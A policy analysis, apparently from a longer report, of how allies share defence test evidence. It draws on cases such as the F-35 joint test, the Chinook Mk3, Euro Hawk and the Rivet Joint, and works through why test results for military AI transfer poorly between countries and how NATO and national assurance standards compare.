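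Williams and colleagues recommended that partners combine their test programmes early, under a joint directorate in which each side has its own test directors, officers and analysts. They estimated that testing takes up 10–15% of research and development spending, which made duplicate tests worth avoiding. They also insisted that test data come from the current version of the European system, because past data had drawn accusations of being out of date. This rule matters even more for AI models that partners keep retraining.

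Their handbook also describes a dispute between GAO and an Army office over what a test was for. GAO complained that the tests would not show whether the equipment met the needs of troops in the field. The Army answered that it meant only to prove that the European technology had been transferred successfully and would test suitability later. A partner that took the transfer results as proof of suitability would have misunderstood them, even if every number was correct.

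Allies can also share the simulations they use for testing. During the Roland work, American and NATO organisations exchanged two computer models of air defence battles. One represented the fighting in general terms over digitised terrain, while the other modelled weapons in more technical detail and handled jamming better. Malone considered the exchange an excellent, if quiet, step towards standardisation, but warned that analysts can set up a simulation to make a chosen system look best. The same risk applies to the shared test environment that the AUKUS navies planned for 2026.

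### The network today

The main American framework for testing with allies is the International Test and Evaluation Program, which dates from a 2001 law. Before that, allies mostly obtained American test services through arms sales. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has run the programme since 2003.

The United States had 12 bilateral memorandums and two multilateral ones in fiscal year 2024, according to DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program*. One multilateral memorandum is with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The other, signed in January 2020, is with France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The memorandums set general terms, and the partners then negotiate arrangements for particular work.

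DOT&E lists 33 arrangements in effect that year. Their titles and descriptions sort as follows.

| Type of arrangement | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a partner's ranges or facilities | 22 | Germany tests a new assault rifle at American desert, cold-weather and tropical sites |
| Working group | 4 | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US work on the cybersecurity of coalition missions and joint weapons |
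| Joint test | 3 | Australia, Canada, the UK and the US test aircraft electronic warfare equipment |
| Transfer of test equipment | 2 | The US Army supplies Germany with instruments for testing robotic vehicles |
| General memorandum | 2 | Japan and the US allow for test cooperation until 2049 |

Two-thirds of the network therefore consists of borrowed ranges. None of the 33 descriptions includes a promise to accept a partner's results. The categories are somewhat imprecise, because DOT&E lists the missile defence trials at Britain's Hebrides range under use of facilities, although the 2023 round involved 12 allied and partner nations and 24 ships.

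Using an ally's test range is still valuable, including for systems that depend on local conditions. Under one arrangement, the US tests its own oceanographic and acoustic equipment from a Norwegian vessel in Norwegian waters, partly to learn how movements in the sea change the way sound travels. Such variation can cause errors in a sonar model trained elsewhere, and testing in an ally's waters can reveal them even if the ally never sees the model.

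DOT&E was already describing recent arrangements on autonomous and robotic systems in its report for fiscal 2018. By 2024 three of the 33 concerned them:

- **Instruments for Germany.** From October 2020 the US Army's test command could transfer data-recording instruments and software tools to the German armed forces' robotics research centre in Koblenz. Germany would use them to standardise its test procedures, data analysis and methods for autonomous robotic vehicles. The arrangement was due to end in October 2024.
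- **A working group with Germany.** This runs from April 2018 to April 2028. The two countries try to harmonise their test instruments and their requirements for autonomous and robotic systems, study whether to run joint tests, and exchange data reports on particular problems.
- **A working group with Italy.** This runs from January 2020 to January 2030, and the US Army leads it. The members exchange test operating procedures for the manoeuvrability of unmanned vehicles and for "weaponized autonomous platforms", and share progress on measurement techniques such as precision tracking.

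The three arrangements are useful groundwork. If German and American instruments record a vehicle's path in the same way, engineers in both countries can read each other's data. But the arrangements mostly concern how to measure, and leave open how much error the partners should tolerate. Precise tracking can show that a vehicle turned left, but testers also need to know whether it turned because it mistook a tractor for a tank. Two of the three focus on land vehicles, and none includes Britain or Australia, whose work with the United States on autonomy comes under AUKUS.

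### The F-35 test agreement

In July 2014 the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Australia agreed to carry out the F-35 fighter's initial operational testing together. The text of the agreement, in the US Department of State's *Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2014), is far more detailed than the short descriptions in DOT&E's list. It mostly sets out who pays, who makes decisions and who can see which information. It also has a liability clause, which raises separate legal questions.

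| Country | Share of the $550.87 million cost ceiling | Test aircraft | Votes on the executive committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $449.40 million (82%) | 18 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | $44.97 million (8%) | 2 | 1 |
| Netherlands | $37.50 million (7%) | 2 | 0 |
| Australia | $19.00 million (3%) | 0 | 0 |

The heads of the Air Force and Navy operational test organisations held the two American votes, and the Air Force's representative chaired the committee. If the members could not reach a timely decision, work continued under the American officer who directed the test team. All four countries did have a say on financial procedures and on the sections of the management plan that concerned them.

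The testing had to follow a detailed plan approved by DOT&E. A partner could add tests at its own expense to meet a national need, such as checking that the aircraft worked with the partner's own equipment, if they did not interfere with the main programme and the American director consented. The partners therefore shared one common test, but an American office decided what counted as adequate testing.

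The partners did not have to accept American conclusions. The United States was to give them its test report, subject to disclosure laws, and each could write its own report to support decisions on production and fielding. Australia could place staff in the test team and reach its own conclusions for 3% of the cost and with no aircraft in the trials. That looks like a good bargain, though its value depended on how much the Australians could see.

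US disclosure laws, regulations and policies governed which activities the other countries' staff could join. Results produced during the project were free to all four partners, subject to national disclosure rules, and the partners promised their best efforts to share as much as those rules allowed. A country holding information from outside the project would consult the country asking for it, then decide for itself whether the information was "necessary to" or "useful in" the work. Partners other than the US needed written American consent to use the project's results for anything except the F-35.

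The rule on outside information would matter a great deal for AI because most of a model's training data, and often the model itself, exists before a joint test begins. Under terms like these, the country that held the training data would decide whether its partners needed it. The partners could see the system fail in a trial and still lack the data to find out why.

The arrangement was slow to produce a result. DOT&E's director signed the report on initial operational testing in early 2024, after the partners had been buying F-35s for years, and shared it with American defence leaders and congressional committees. Part of the evidence came from a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, because testers could not recreate dense enemy defences in the open air.

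The partners have since made separate arrangements for follow-on testing. In October 2023, Australia and Britain joined a ten-year cooperative arrangement with the United States, whose aims include eliminating redundant test costs and providing test reports. The Netherlands has had a separate arrangement since May 2024, which DOT&E classes as use of facilities. The F-35 partners have thus tested together or on the same ranges for a decade, without a general commitment to accept one another's conclusions.

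### The 2025 cuts

In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to shed work that he considered redundant or that the law did not require. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) presented this as a way to get the best systems to troops quickly. The office had 94 staff and was to keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth also ordered its contractor support to end within seven days, subject to requests for exceptions, and expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to The Washington Times (2025).

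The international programme survived. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) still lists it among the office's assigned duties and devotes a section to it. The programme's basis in a 2001 law probably helped, since Hegseth was targeting work not required by law. The existing memorandums bind governments, so they did not lapse when staff left. But the office still has to negotiate new arrangements, amend old ones and chase late paperwork. In fiscal 2024 it signed 16 new agreements, annexes and amendments. With half the staff, this work is likely to slow down, especially on a subject as unsettled as autonomy.

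CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do all its work, "especially the annual report". The office did publish the report, though it was over 100 pages shorter than the previous one. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, about the same rate as in the previous nine years. It also rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations, so it could still refuse to approve weak testing. However, these figures cover the year to September 2025, and only four months of that year followed the cuts, so much of the work behind them must have been complete before the cuts.

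The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog, reported that the number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 251 to 152 after the cuts. The office counted 173 systems at the end of September 2025 and said it had merged some entries as well as removing others, so the drop in scrutiny is probably smaller than the drop in the count.

This matters to allies because some of them depend on the office's judgement. The F-35 partners agreed to test under a plan that DOT&E had approved, assuming that someone independent of the programme would check it. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that programme managers and manufacturers may not tell you whether "you tested right". If fewer people check American test plans, a partner that recognises the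 results gets weaker assurance than before, even though the agreement's wording hasn't changed. The partner could compensate by reading the plans more closely itself, if disclosure rules let it see them.

Outsiders also have more trouble following the work. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, including the reports that list the international arrangements. The Pentagon said it did this to strengthen operational security. POGO found in mid-August that the files were still online for anyone who knew their addresses, and published its own links. Allied governments presumably have other channels, but their parliaments and researchers often rely on the public reports.

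DOT&E's latest report includes a jointly developed system that is closer to military AI than a fighter is. The US Air Force worked with the Royal Canadian Air Force on cloud-based software that combines air defence information into one picture and offers automated decision aids. It is due to replace the older system at four American air defence sectors and one Canadian one. Developers have issued test releases roughly every three months since June 2023, and US Air Force operational testers observed them all. In September 2025 those testers carried out a formal assessment to help the two countries' joint air defence command decide whether to accept the software for operations. The assessment was about a year late because the software had not been mature enough. DOT&E judged the testing adequate to inform that decision, so the Canadian sector may come to rely on software that American testers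 formally assessed.

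## When one ally's proof of safety does not satisfy another

The United States and Canada run their air defence through a joint command, so one assessment of shared software can serve both countries. Most allied projects have no such command, and one state's test report may not satisfy another state's officials.

### What recognition covers

Airworthiness regulators have gone further than the test organisations behind the range-sharing arrangements in recognition, the acceptance of an ally's evidence or certification in place of one's own. Their rules distinguish between recognising a foreign regulator and accepting a particular piece of its work, such as the certificate for one type of aircraft. Recognising a regulator means having compared its rules and procedures with one's own and trusting them for stated purposes. This makes it easier to accept the regulator's certificate but does not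 guarantee acceptance.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which regulates military flying, does not let officials use the work of a regulator it recognises "without further analysis". Under its guidance, *MAA Recognition*, the team responsible for the aircraft must still assess that work and deal with any differences that create a risk.

The MAA uses a process that European governments developed together. The European Defence Agency's *EMAD R Recognition Process* (2025) says authorities should compare before accepting each other's work, because nations may work to different standards and with "a different risk appetite". An authority that takes another's work "at face value" may therefore approve a product below its usual standard. The foreign authority answers a long questionnaire about its organisation and, where relevant, about how it inspects aircraft, oversees factories and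 certifies designs. The assessment takes three or four days and does not cover the quality of the other country's certification code, because that would take months. Accepting documents for a particular aircraft requires a further agreement that names the programme, and even then a state cannot transfer its responsibility for airworthiness to another.

As of August 2026, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) recognised 16 regulators in 13 countries, according to its *MAA Recognised Military Airworthiness Regulators* (2026). Each recognition has a scope and an expiry date. Britain recognises Norway's regulator for maintenance but not for certifying aircraft. It recognises Australia's authority and the US Air Force's for certification, both until 2030. *Recognition of other Aviation Authorities*, from the Australian regulator DASA, explains that Australia follows a similar process and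 attaches caveats that set minimum checks. The AUKUS partners therefore have a working system for relying on each other's aircraft paperwork.

### Three grounds for refusal

An authority may turn down an ally's evidence on any of three grounds, and each has a different remedy.

- **The evidence is missing.** Nobody has it, because nobody ran the test or kept the record. Somebody has to produce it, however good relations between the allies are.
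- **The evidence is secret.** It exists, but its owner will not or may not release it, because of classification, export law or commercial rights. The remedy is permission, and more testing by the owner won't help.
- **The evidence follows another method.** The partner can read it, but it answers a different question from the one the partner's rules ask. A record of safe flying hours does not satisfy a rule that requires engineers to analyse the software itself. The partner must repeat the work its own way or find grounds to treat the two methods as equivalent.

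Real disputes tend to mix these grounds, as three aircraft programmes show.

### The Chinook Mk3

In 1995 the UK Ministry of Defence ordered 14 Chinook transport helicopters from Boeing. Six flew satisfactorily from delivery. The other eight, the Mk3 version modified for special forces, cost £259 million and arrived in December 2001. In 2004 the RAF could still fly them only in clear weather and above 500 feet, according to Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004).

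The magazine blamed unreliable cockpit software. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) had reported a slightly different problem, "insufficient evidence" that the software met British defence standards. This meant that nobody could show the software was safe, though it had not been found to be dangerous.

The main obstacle was commercial secrecy. The Ministry of Defence had bought the Chinook Mk3 helicopters without securing access to the software's source code, and so could not show that the cockpit met British airworthiness standards, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). The National Audit Office's *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (2008) notes that the contract had not required anyone to analyse the software to British standards, and that Boeing had fulfilled its obligations. A supplier can therefore meet its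 contract and still leave the buyer unable to certify the aircraft.

Britain also had little chance of relying on another country's proof of safety. The Independent, quoting the 2004 audit, described the cockpit as a "unique" mixture of digital and analogue equipment. A fully digital cockpit like the one the Dutch air force had ordered would have exceeded the budget. Choosing the cheaper cockpit probably prevented Britain from using Dutch experience.

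The ministry spent years on Fix to Field, a project to make the Mk3 airworthy for special operations. In March 2007 it abandoned the project and decided to convert the helicopters back to roughly the Mk2 standard, because troops in Afghanistan needed them. The total cost was about £422 million, or more than £52 million per helicopter. A modified helicopter made its first successful test flight in July 2009, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Military equipment (post-conflict)*.

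Keeping the Mk3 on the ground was also dangerous. The Public Accounts Committee found that British troops had made more dangerous journeys by road because they had fewer helicopters. Special forces flew older Chinooks with a bolt-on night-flying package that made them harder to fly, and commanders rated the package a key safety risk. Flying the Mk3 with unproven software might have been safer overall, but the ministry could not make that comparison with any confidence because it lacked the evidence to judge how safe the software was.

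The committee wanted the ministry to have better access to code and to give weight to other nations' safety records. The ministry replied in 2009, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth*, a collection of government answers to the committee. It promised not to sign contracts until it had arranged access to essential source code or found another way to assure safety. It would also count a refusal of access against a bidder. It would consider foreign safety records if an overseas body had already certified the system and could demonstrate its competence. The safety case would still have to address differences in "the operating environment and proposed usage", a condition that matters a great deal for AI.

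### Euro Hawk

Germany planned to buy five Euro Hawks, large uncrewed aircraft that intercept radio and radar signals from high altitude. Northrop Grumman supplied the airframe, a version of the American Global Hawk, and the European company EADS Cassidian supplied the sensors and ground stations. The first aircraft arrived in July 2011 and flew development missions from an airbase near Munich. In May 2013 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, stopped the purchase of the other four, as AIN reported in *Germany Cancels Further Euro Hawk Procurement* (2013).

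AIN, an aviation news service, described the decision as a cost-cutting measure. The minister was worried mostly about the cost of certification. Early estimates put this at several hundred million euros, according to a paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The same paper lists about €261 million already spent on the aircraft, €249 million on developing the sensor system and €52 million on testing it, a total of €562 million. German media had put the figure at €508 million, according to AIN's *Germany Cancels Euro Hawk UAV Order* (2013).

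The Free Democrats (FDP) gave one explanation for the high cost of certification in their *Euro Hawk* statement. They said the American partners either could not produce the documents that German certification required or could not pass them on under US rules, so Germany would have had to create the evidence afterwards at great expense. The party did not say how much of the evidence was missing and how much was withheld. An agreement between the two governments might have released the withheld documents, but it could not have supplied the missing ones.

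The Free Democrats were the junior party in the governing coalition and were defending the minister, so they had a reason to point to the Americans and to decisions made before de Maizière took office in 2011. But an auditor, Angelika Bauch, told the parliamentary inquiry that "project controls did not work" and that the ministry should have reassessed the programme in 2011, according to Shephard Media's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures*. In a question printed in the Bundestag's *Fragen gemäß Nummer 15 der Richtlinien für die Fragestunde* (2013), an opposition member dated the discovery of the certification problem to the end of 2011, about a year and a half before the cancellation. The Americans' documents may explain why the aircraft could not be certified, but not why Germany took so long to act.

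The minister wanted to keep the signals-intelligence system. Germany had paid to develop its sensors and knew them well. The problem was the airframe, whose history Germany could not examine.

### The Rivet Joint

Britain's RC-135 Rivet Joint, an aircraft for intercepting signals, entered service. The UK set aside £633 million for three, according to AIN's *Rivet Joint Airworthiness Questioned by UK* (2013). The American company L-3 Communications converted them from tankers built in the 1960s, and the first reached Britain in November 2013.

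The main obstacle was the ordinary parts of the aircraft, not secrecy. Before delivery, Air Marshal Simon Bollom, a senior procurement officer, warned that the safety evidence "may be limited, or not exist at all", according to FlightGlobal's *UK facing certification challenge on RAF Airseeker fleet* (Airseeker was the British name for the programme). By contrast, a US official told AIN that Britain had "unprecedented and total" access to the highly classified intelligence systems on board.

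The Rivet Joint could not complete two of the six parts of the MAA's certification process. Officials could not establish an agreed set of design requirements, called the type certification basis, and so could not show that the aircraft met it. Aviation Week's *U.K. Rivet Joint Finally Flies* reports that in the United States the type had in effect received "grandfather rights", an exemption for older designs. British officials therefore had little evidence of how the Americans had set its flight limits. The British airframes also came from a different Boeing model than the American ones, as Global Aviation Resource's *The RAF's RC-135 Rivet Joint takes to the sky* (2014) points out, so the long American flying record was for a closely related aircraft rather than an identical one.

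QinetiQ, a British firm helping to build the safety case, sent the US Air Force so many questions that the Americans tired of answering and referred them to Boeing. MAA officials said that recognising the US Air Force's regulator, a process Britain had not yet completed, would not have been a "silver bullet". Recognition would not have given Britain records that the regulator never had.

In December 2011 the MAA and the ministry's procurement organisation agreed on an alternative way to produce the missing evidence. The procurement organisation analysed the aircraft's structure, examined it zone by zone and carried out audits, and the MAA reviewed the results. The MAA's head, Air Marshal Richard Garwood, told Aviation Week, "We haven't changed the rules, but we couldn't apply our own either." A minister, Philip Dunne, later confirmed to Parliament that the aircraft "could not be certified"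 under the MAA's rules (BATTLESPACE Updates, *Parliamentary Questions*, 2014).

British officials accepted the remaining risk. The defence secretary gave permission to depart from the normal process. The MAA sent its findings to the assistant chief of the air staff on 23 April 2014, and a week later that officer, not the regulator, issued an initial release to service. Day-to-day responsibility in the British system rests with operating duty holders, senior officers who are each personally and legally responsible for airworthiness, according to FlightGlobal. Above them are the service chiefs and the defence secretary. The US Air Force's complete faith in the aircraft did not relieve any of these people of responsibility.

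How much risk they accepted is unclear. Garwood called the alternative "an as-safe route", which implies no extra risk. Bollom had earlier suggested that duty holders might end up accepting more risk because of the aircraft's importance. Both accounts could be true at different stages, but outsiders without the safety case cannot tell which describes the final decision. RAF crews had been flying on American Rivet Joints while the British aircraft waited, so Britain had already been willing to rely on American judgement for those crews.

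When the RAF later fitted a modern flight deck to the Rivet Joint, the ministry secured British certification for it, according to the Royal Air Force's *Upgraded Rivet Joint Aircraft operational again*. This suggests that the old paperwork was the real problem.

### Limits of the comparison

All three aircraft were American designs that a European government bought or adapted, so they offer limited evidence about co-development. Britain and Germany became involved after American engineers had settled most of the design, and they had to ask for evidence that nobody had planned to give them. Partners who start together can specify the evidence at the outset and make sure that somebody keeps it. General Atomics in effect specified the evidence at the outset for the Protector, a drone it built to a NATO standard and backed with over 140,000 pages of technical data.

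The cases also show only Europeans questioning American proof of safety, whereas under AUKUS the United States may have to judge a British or Australian model. All of them involved trouble, but several other aircraft, including an Airbus tanker and a naval trainer, had passed through the MAA's new system by the time Bollom gave his warning, some of them after delays.

The comparison is still useful because a country can be a full partner in one part of a system and only a buyer of another, as Germany was with the Euro Hawk. In an AI project, three countries might design a sonar classifier together on top of a model that one of them had trained years earlier.

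### Why AI evidence travels less well

Regulators have begun to work on AI. In February 2024 the Military Aviation Authority issued a notice on the use of AI in safety-critical aircraft systems, according to its *MAA Regulatory Notices* (2025). But AI performance depends more on conditions than an airframe's does, so an ally's test score can mislead even if everyone is honest, as a simple calculation shows.

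In an invented example, a detector finds 98% of targets in calm seas and 83% in rough seas. The country that built it tests it on recordings that are 80% calm and 20% rough, to match its own waters. Its partner operates in seas that are rough 80% of the time.

| | Share calm | Share rough | Calculation | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's test | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 83 | 95% |
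| Partner's waters | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 83 | 86% |

The same detector misses 5 targets in every 100 for the builder and 14 for the partner. If both countries require it to detect 90% of targets, it passes in the builder's country but fails in the partner's. The partner could have calculated this in advance if it had the separate scores for calm and rough seas. With these scores, the detector reaches 90% only where seas are calm at least 47% of the time.

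Suppose the builder reports only the 95% and the 80–20 mix. The score is correct, but the partner can work out very little from it about how the detector will perform in its own conditions. The detector might find every target in calm seas and 75% in rough ones, which averages 95% in the builder's test but 80% in the partner's conditions. Or it might do better in rough seas than in calm ones, and the partner could get almost 99%.

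A model's alarms also become less reliable where submarines are rarer. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 sounds, the model caught 90 of 100 submarines and raised 60 false alarms, so 60% of its alarms were correct. If it moved to waters where only 10 of 10,000 sounds came from submarines, and performed exactly as well on each kind of sound, it would catch 9 submarines and still raise about 60 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms would be correct. A crew that learned to trust the model's alarms in the original waters would be wrong to trust them as much in the new ones.

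These calculations assume that both navies mean the same thing by "rough" and that their waters differ only in sea state. The partner may also have different shipping and marine life in its waters, use another type of sonobuoy and need to find different submarines. Breaking results down by condition helps only with the conditions that were recorded.

### What 300 clean trials show

Some failures are rare but serious, such as software labeling a friendly submarine as hostile. If testers run 300 trials and see no such failure, the true failure rate could still be above zero.

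If the true failure rate is *p*, each trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so testers who see no failures in 300 trials can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. They have not shown that it is zero, or even that it is below one in 500.

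Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Testers need about 3,000 failure-free trials to bring the bound down to one failure in 1,000. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred clips from one afternoon's recording of one ship are closer to a single trial than to 300. If 240 of the trials took place in calm seas and 60 in rough, only the 60 provide evidence about rough seas. The bound for rough seas is then about 5%, five times the one in the report's summary, and it is the figure that matters most to the partner operating there.

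The bound also lapses when engineers retrain the model, unless they can argue convincingly that the update left its behaviour alone.

### What a partner would need to see

Access to the code would have helped Britain greatly with the Chinook, because its engineers could have analysed the instructions. The same access would help less with a machine-learning model, which consists mostly of a very large set of learned numbers that engineers cannot read as they read instructions. To judge whether an ally's results apply to its own forces, a partner government would need four other things.

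| Evidence | What the partner can do with it | Why the owner might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Data description: where, when and with which sensors people recorded the training and test data, and how they labelled it | Compare those conditions with its own | It may reveal where the owner's submarines and aircraft have been listening, and how well they hear |
| Test conditions, with the number of trials and the results for each | Calculate a score and an upper bound on failures for its own waters | It shows an enemy where the system is weak |
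| Failure cases: the particular targets missed and false alarms raised | Look for a common cause that is also present in its own waters | An enemy could copy the cause deliberately, and the maker could lose sales |
| Version history: each retraining, the data added and the tests repeated | Check that the evidence belongs to the version it received | It may expose a company's methods, or show how long a known fault remained |

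Some of these reasons are good. A list of the sounds that defeat a sonar classifier would be extremely valuable to the navy the classifier is meant to detect, and each additional country that holds the list could leak it. Other reasons mainly protect somebody's reputation or profit. The partner has trouble telling which kind of reason it has been given, because it hears "we cannot release that" in either case. The European recognition process calls for authorities to identify constraints such as intellectual property rights before the assessment begins, and to write down how they will resolve them. Allies developing AI together could do the same before they train anything, when each still has something to gain from agreeing.

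The three grounds for refusal apply here too. If nobody recorded the sea state during the trials, the owner cannot supply a breakdown by condition, even if it is willing to share one. If the recordings come from a secret patrol, the owner could still describe them in broad terms, for example by giving the season and water depth but not the location. If one navy counts a detection when the software first raises an alarm and another counts it only when an operator confirms it, the partners need the individual trial records to convert one score into the other.

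A partner can get around some of the secrecy by running a sealed model from the owner on its own recordings, without seeing the training data or the owner's record of failures. This gives it a score for its own waters on a test set the owner has never seen. That score is probably the best single piece of evidence the partner could have, and getting it costs much less than retesting a missile. But the partner needs enough labelled recordings, including some of rare targets, and a small navy may not have them. If the score is poor, the partner also cannot find out why and must depend on the owner to fix the model.

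## Common standards for assuring military AI

A navy that tests an ally's sealed sonar model on its own recordings can compare its results with the ally's only if both count detections in the same way. A common standard would settle the counting method before the model was shared. NATO, the European Defence Agency and all three AUKUS governments have published documents on assuring military AI. These documents appear to set out similar values, but they differ in how much they cover beyond those values.

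They can reach four layers:

- **Principles** are values, such as "AI should be reliable". Nobody can fail a system on a principle alone, because almost any developer can argue that its product is reliable.
- **Required processes** are steps that somebody must take, such as analysing hazards or naming an official who accepts the risk. An auditor can find that a team skipped a step, but a team can take every step and still build a poor model.
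- **Test methods** set out how to run a test: which recordings to use, how many trials to run, what counts as a detection. Two laboratories that apply the same method to the same model should get about the same result.
- **Pass marks** are the numbers a system has to reach, such as 90% recall in rough seas.

Allies don't necessarily need the same pass marks, because their missions differ. But without a shared test method, one ally can't tell whether another's test results meet its own pass mark.

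### NATO's unfinished standard

NATO defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In it, members committed to six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability roughly means that people can notice when a system misbehaves and switch it off. A year later, ministers endorsed a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member, to put the principles into practice.

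The board first met in February 2023 and started work on a certification standard. NATO (2023) promised the standard by the end of that year and said it would translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances".

Even if the board had met the deadline, the standard would have covered only processes. NATO describes it in the board's terms of reference as "a process standard". NATO's own staff and agencies would have to comply with it, and their project owners would periodically assess their own work against the principles. Member states may use the board's tools but do not have to, so Britain could put a sonar classifier on its own aircraft without needing the certificate.

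The public record contains no finished standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides from NATO headquarters dated May 2024, lists the alliance's milestones up to that year, and a finished standard is not among them. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that the board was still developing the standard. The board still exists, but the timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November, records only the start of the work, nearly three years after the deadline.

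NATO may have finished work that it hasn't made public, as it did with a related tool. In 2023 the Pentagon published a Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive checklist that takes project managers through laws, ethics and good practice. Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said in autumn 2024 that his team had developed a version with NATO and matched it to the alliance's principles. That version was not public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. Such a checklist can get project teams in different countries to ask the same questions, but it doesn't ensure that they measure the answers in the same way.

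NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 but released only a summary with few details at the time, as Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported. One goal in the summary is an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether engineers built a system to its requirements, and validation checks whether it meets users' needs. The landscape is to use the test centres of DIANA, the alliance's innovation accelerator, which had 182 of them in 28 countries by March 2024. The summary also tasks NATO with developing a baseline of best practices for testing and certifying AI, so it evidently had none it considered adequate.

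A network of test centres is valuable, especially for small companies, but it doesn't produce comparable results by itself. If a Danish centre and an Italian one test the same classifier, each using its own methods, they may get different scores, and a buyer in a third country won't know which to believe.

NATO has since concentrated on speed. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025, members aim to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months. The plan includes "NATO standards of approval that build trust", which are meant to help members test products and reduce the risk of investing in them. Six members agreed that month to set up a network of innovation ranges. The Latvian range, for uncrewed systems, began its first testing campaign in March 2026. In July 2026 NATO leaders launched a programme that includes a marketplace for counter-drone systems that are "NATO-tested"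 and "NATO-compatible".

A common test method may be most likely to emerge from NATO's marketplace. A "NATO-tested" label is of little use to buyers who can't find out what the test was, and it is easier to count the drones a system detects than to judge whether the system is "responsible". NATO's public account of the marketplace does not yet include the tests.

### National rules and the European white paper

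Britain's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, has 209 numbered paragraphs and is much longer than anything NATO has published on the subject. Teams must define performance targets for the conditions in which they will use the AI and show, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, that the AI meets them. The UK Ministry of Defence sets no figure for either the targets or the confidence. In a cover note, the ministry says it cannot list which systems comply because compliance depends on how a system does something.

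The closest the directive comes to a pass mark is a comparison between the AI and what it replaces. When AI replaces a person or older software, the team must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may aim to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning no worse overall.

The British rules on data and retesting come closer to a test method. Teams must produce separate data for an independent check by a separate verification team. The tests must cover the whole range of intended conditions, including the edges. After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new, because retraining can make a model fail at things it used to do correctly.

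The level of approval required depends on the ethical risk rating. Officials in the service or organisation concerned can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that oversees joint requirements. Severe or critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Each organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure the right procedures exist but does not test or certify systems.

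It is uncertain how well this works in practice. In its October 2025 report on these officers, the UK Ministry of Defence described its implementation as "at a formative stage" and identified a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest challenge. In the November 2024 cover note to JSP 936, the ministry had called the directive an aiming point because many of the supporting tools were still in development. One of them, the risk assessment toolkit in the directive's second part, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of military AI ethics cards.

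The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported in March, is 11 pages long. Its five principles closely resemble the British ones. It requires "robust Test and Evaluation" but doesn't specify a method, a pass mark or who should do the testing. It is more exact about responsibility. At every stage of a system's life, an Accountable Officer must document and accept its risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them before handing over to the next officer. So if testers found that a classifier performed poorly in shallow water, the squadron's chain of command should hear about it.

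The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI covers test methods in the most detail. It calls for an independent test set and sets required measures, but individual programmes still choose which measures matter and what scores are enough.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) also offers the AI Assurance Toolkit, the successor to the checklist that NATO adapted. CDAO describes it as a self-evaluation resource for project teams. The office has dropped the phrase "ethical considerations" from its description, but the toolkit's purpose is much the same. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a more structured approach for the US defence department. It resembles an assurance case, with evidence ranging from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity tests. The team would keep this evidence up to date after fielding.

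The European Defence Agency, which supports defence cooperation among EU members, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in May 2025. It is non-binding "food for thought" written by people from defence ministries, universities and companies such as Airbus and Thales. It has a chapter on testing and evaluation and recommends a plan for writing defence AI standards, a framework for managing risk, and shared requirements for test infrastructure. These recommendations suggest that European ministries saw the same gap in standards as NATO.

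Civilian standards can't fill that gap yet. The European Defence Agency reported that the bodies writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act would probably miss their April 2025 deadline by several months, and that a review had found many gaps in existing international standards. NATO's delay therefore reflects the difficulty of writing AI standards as well as politics among allies.

The table compares the five approaches.

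| Document | Who must test | Against what | Who signs off | Deepest layer reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
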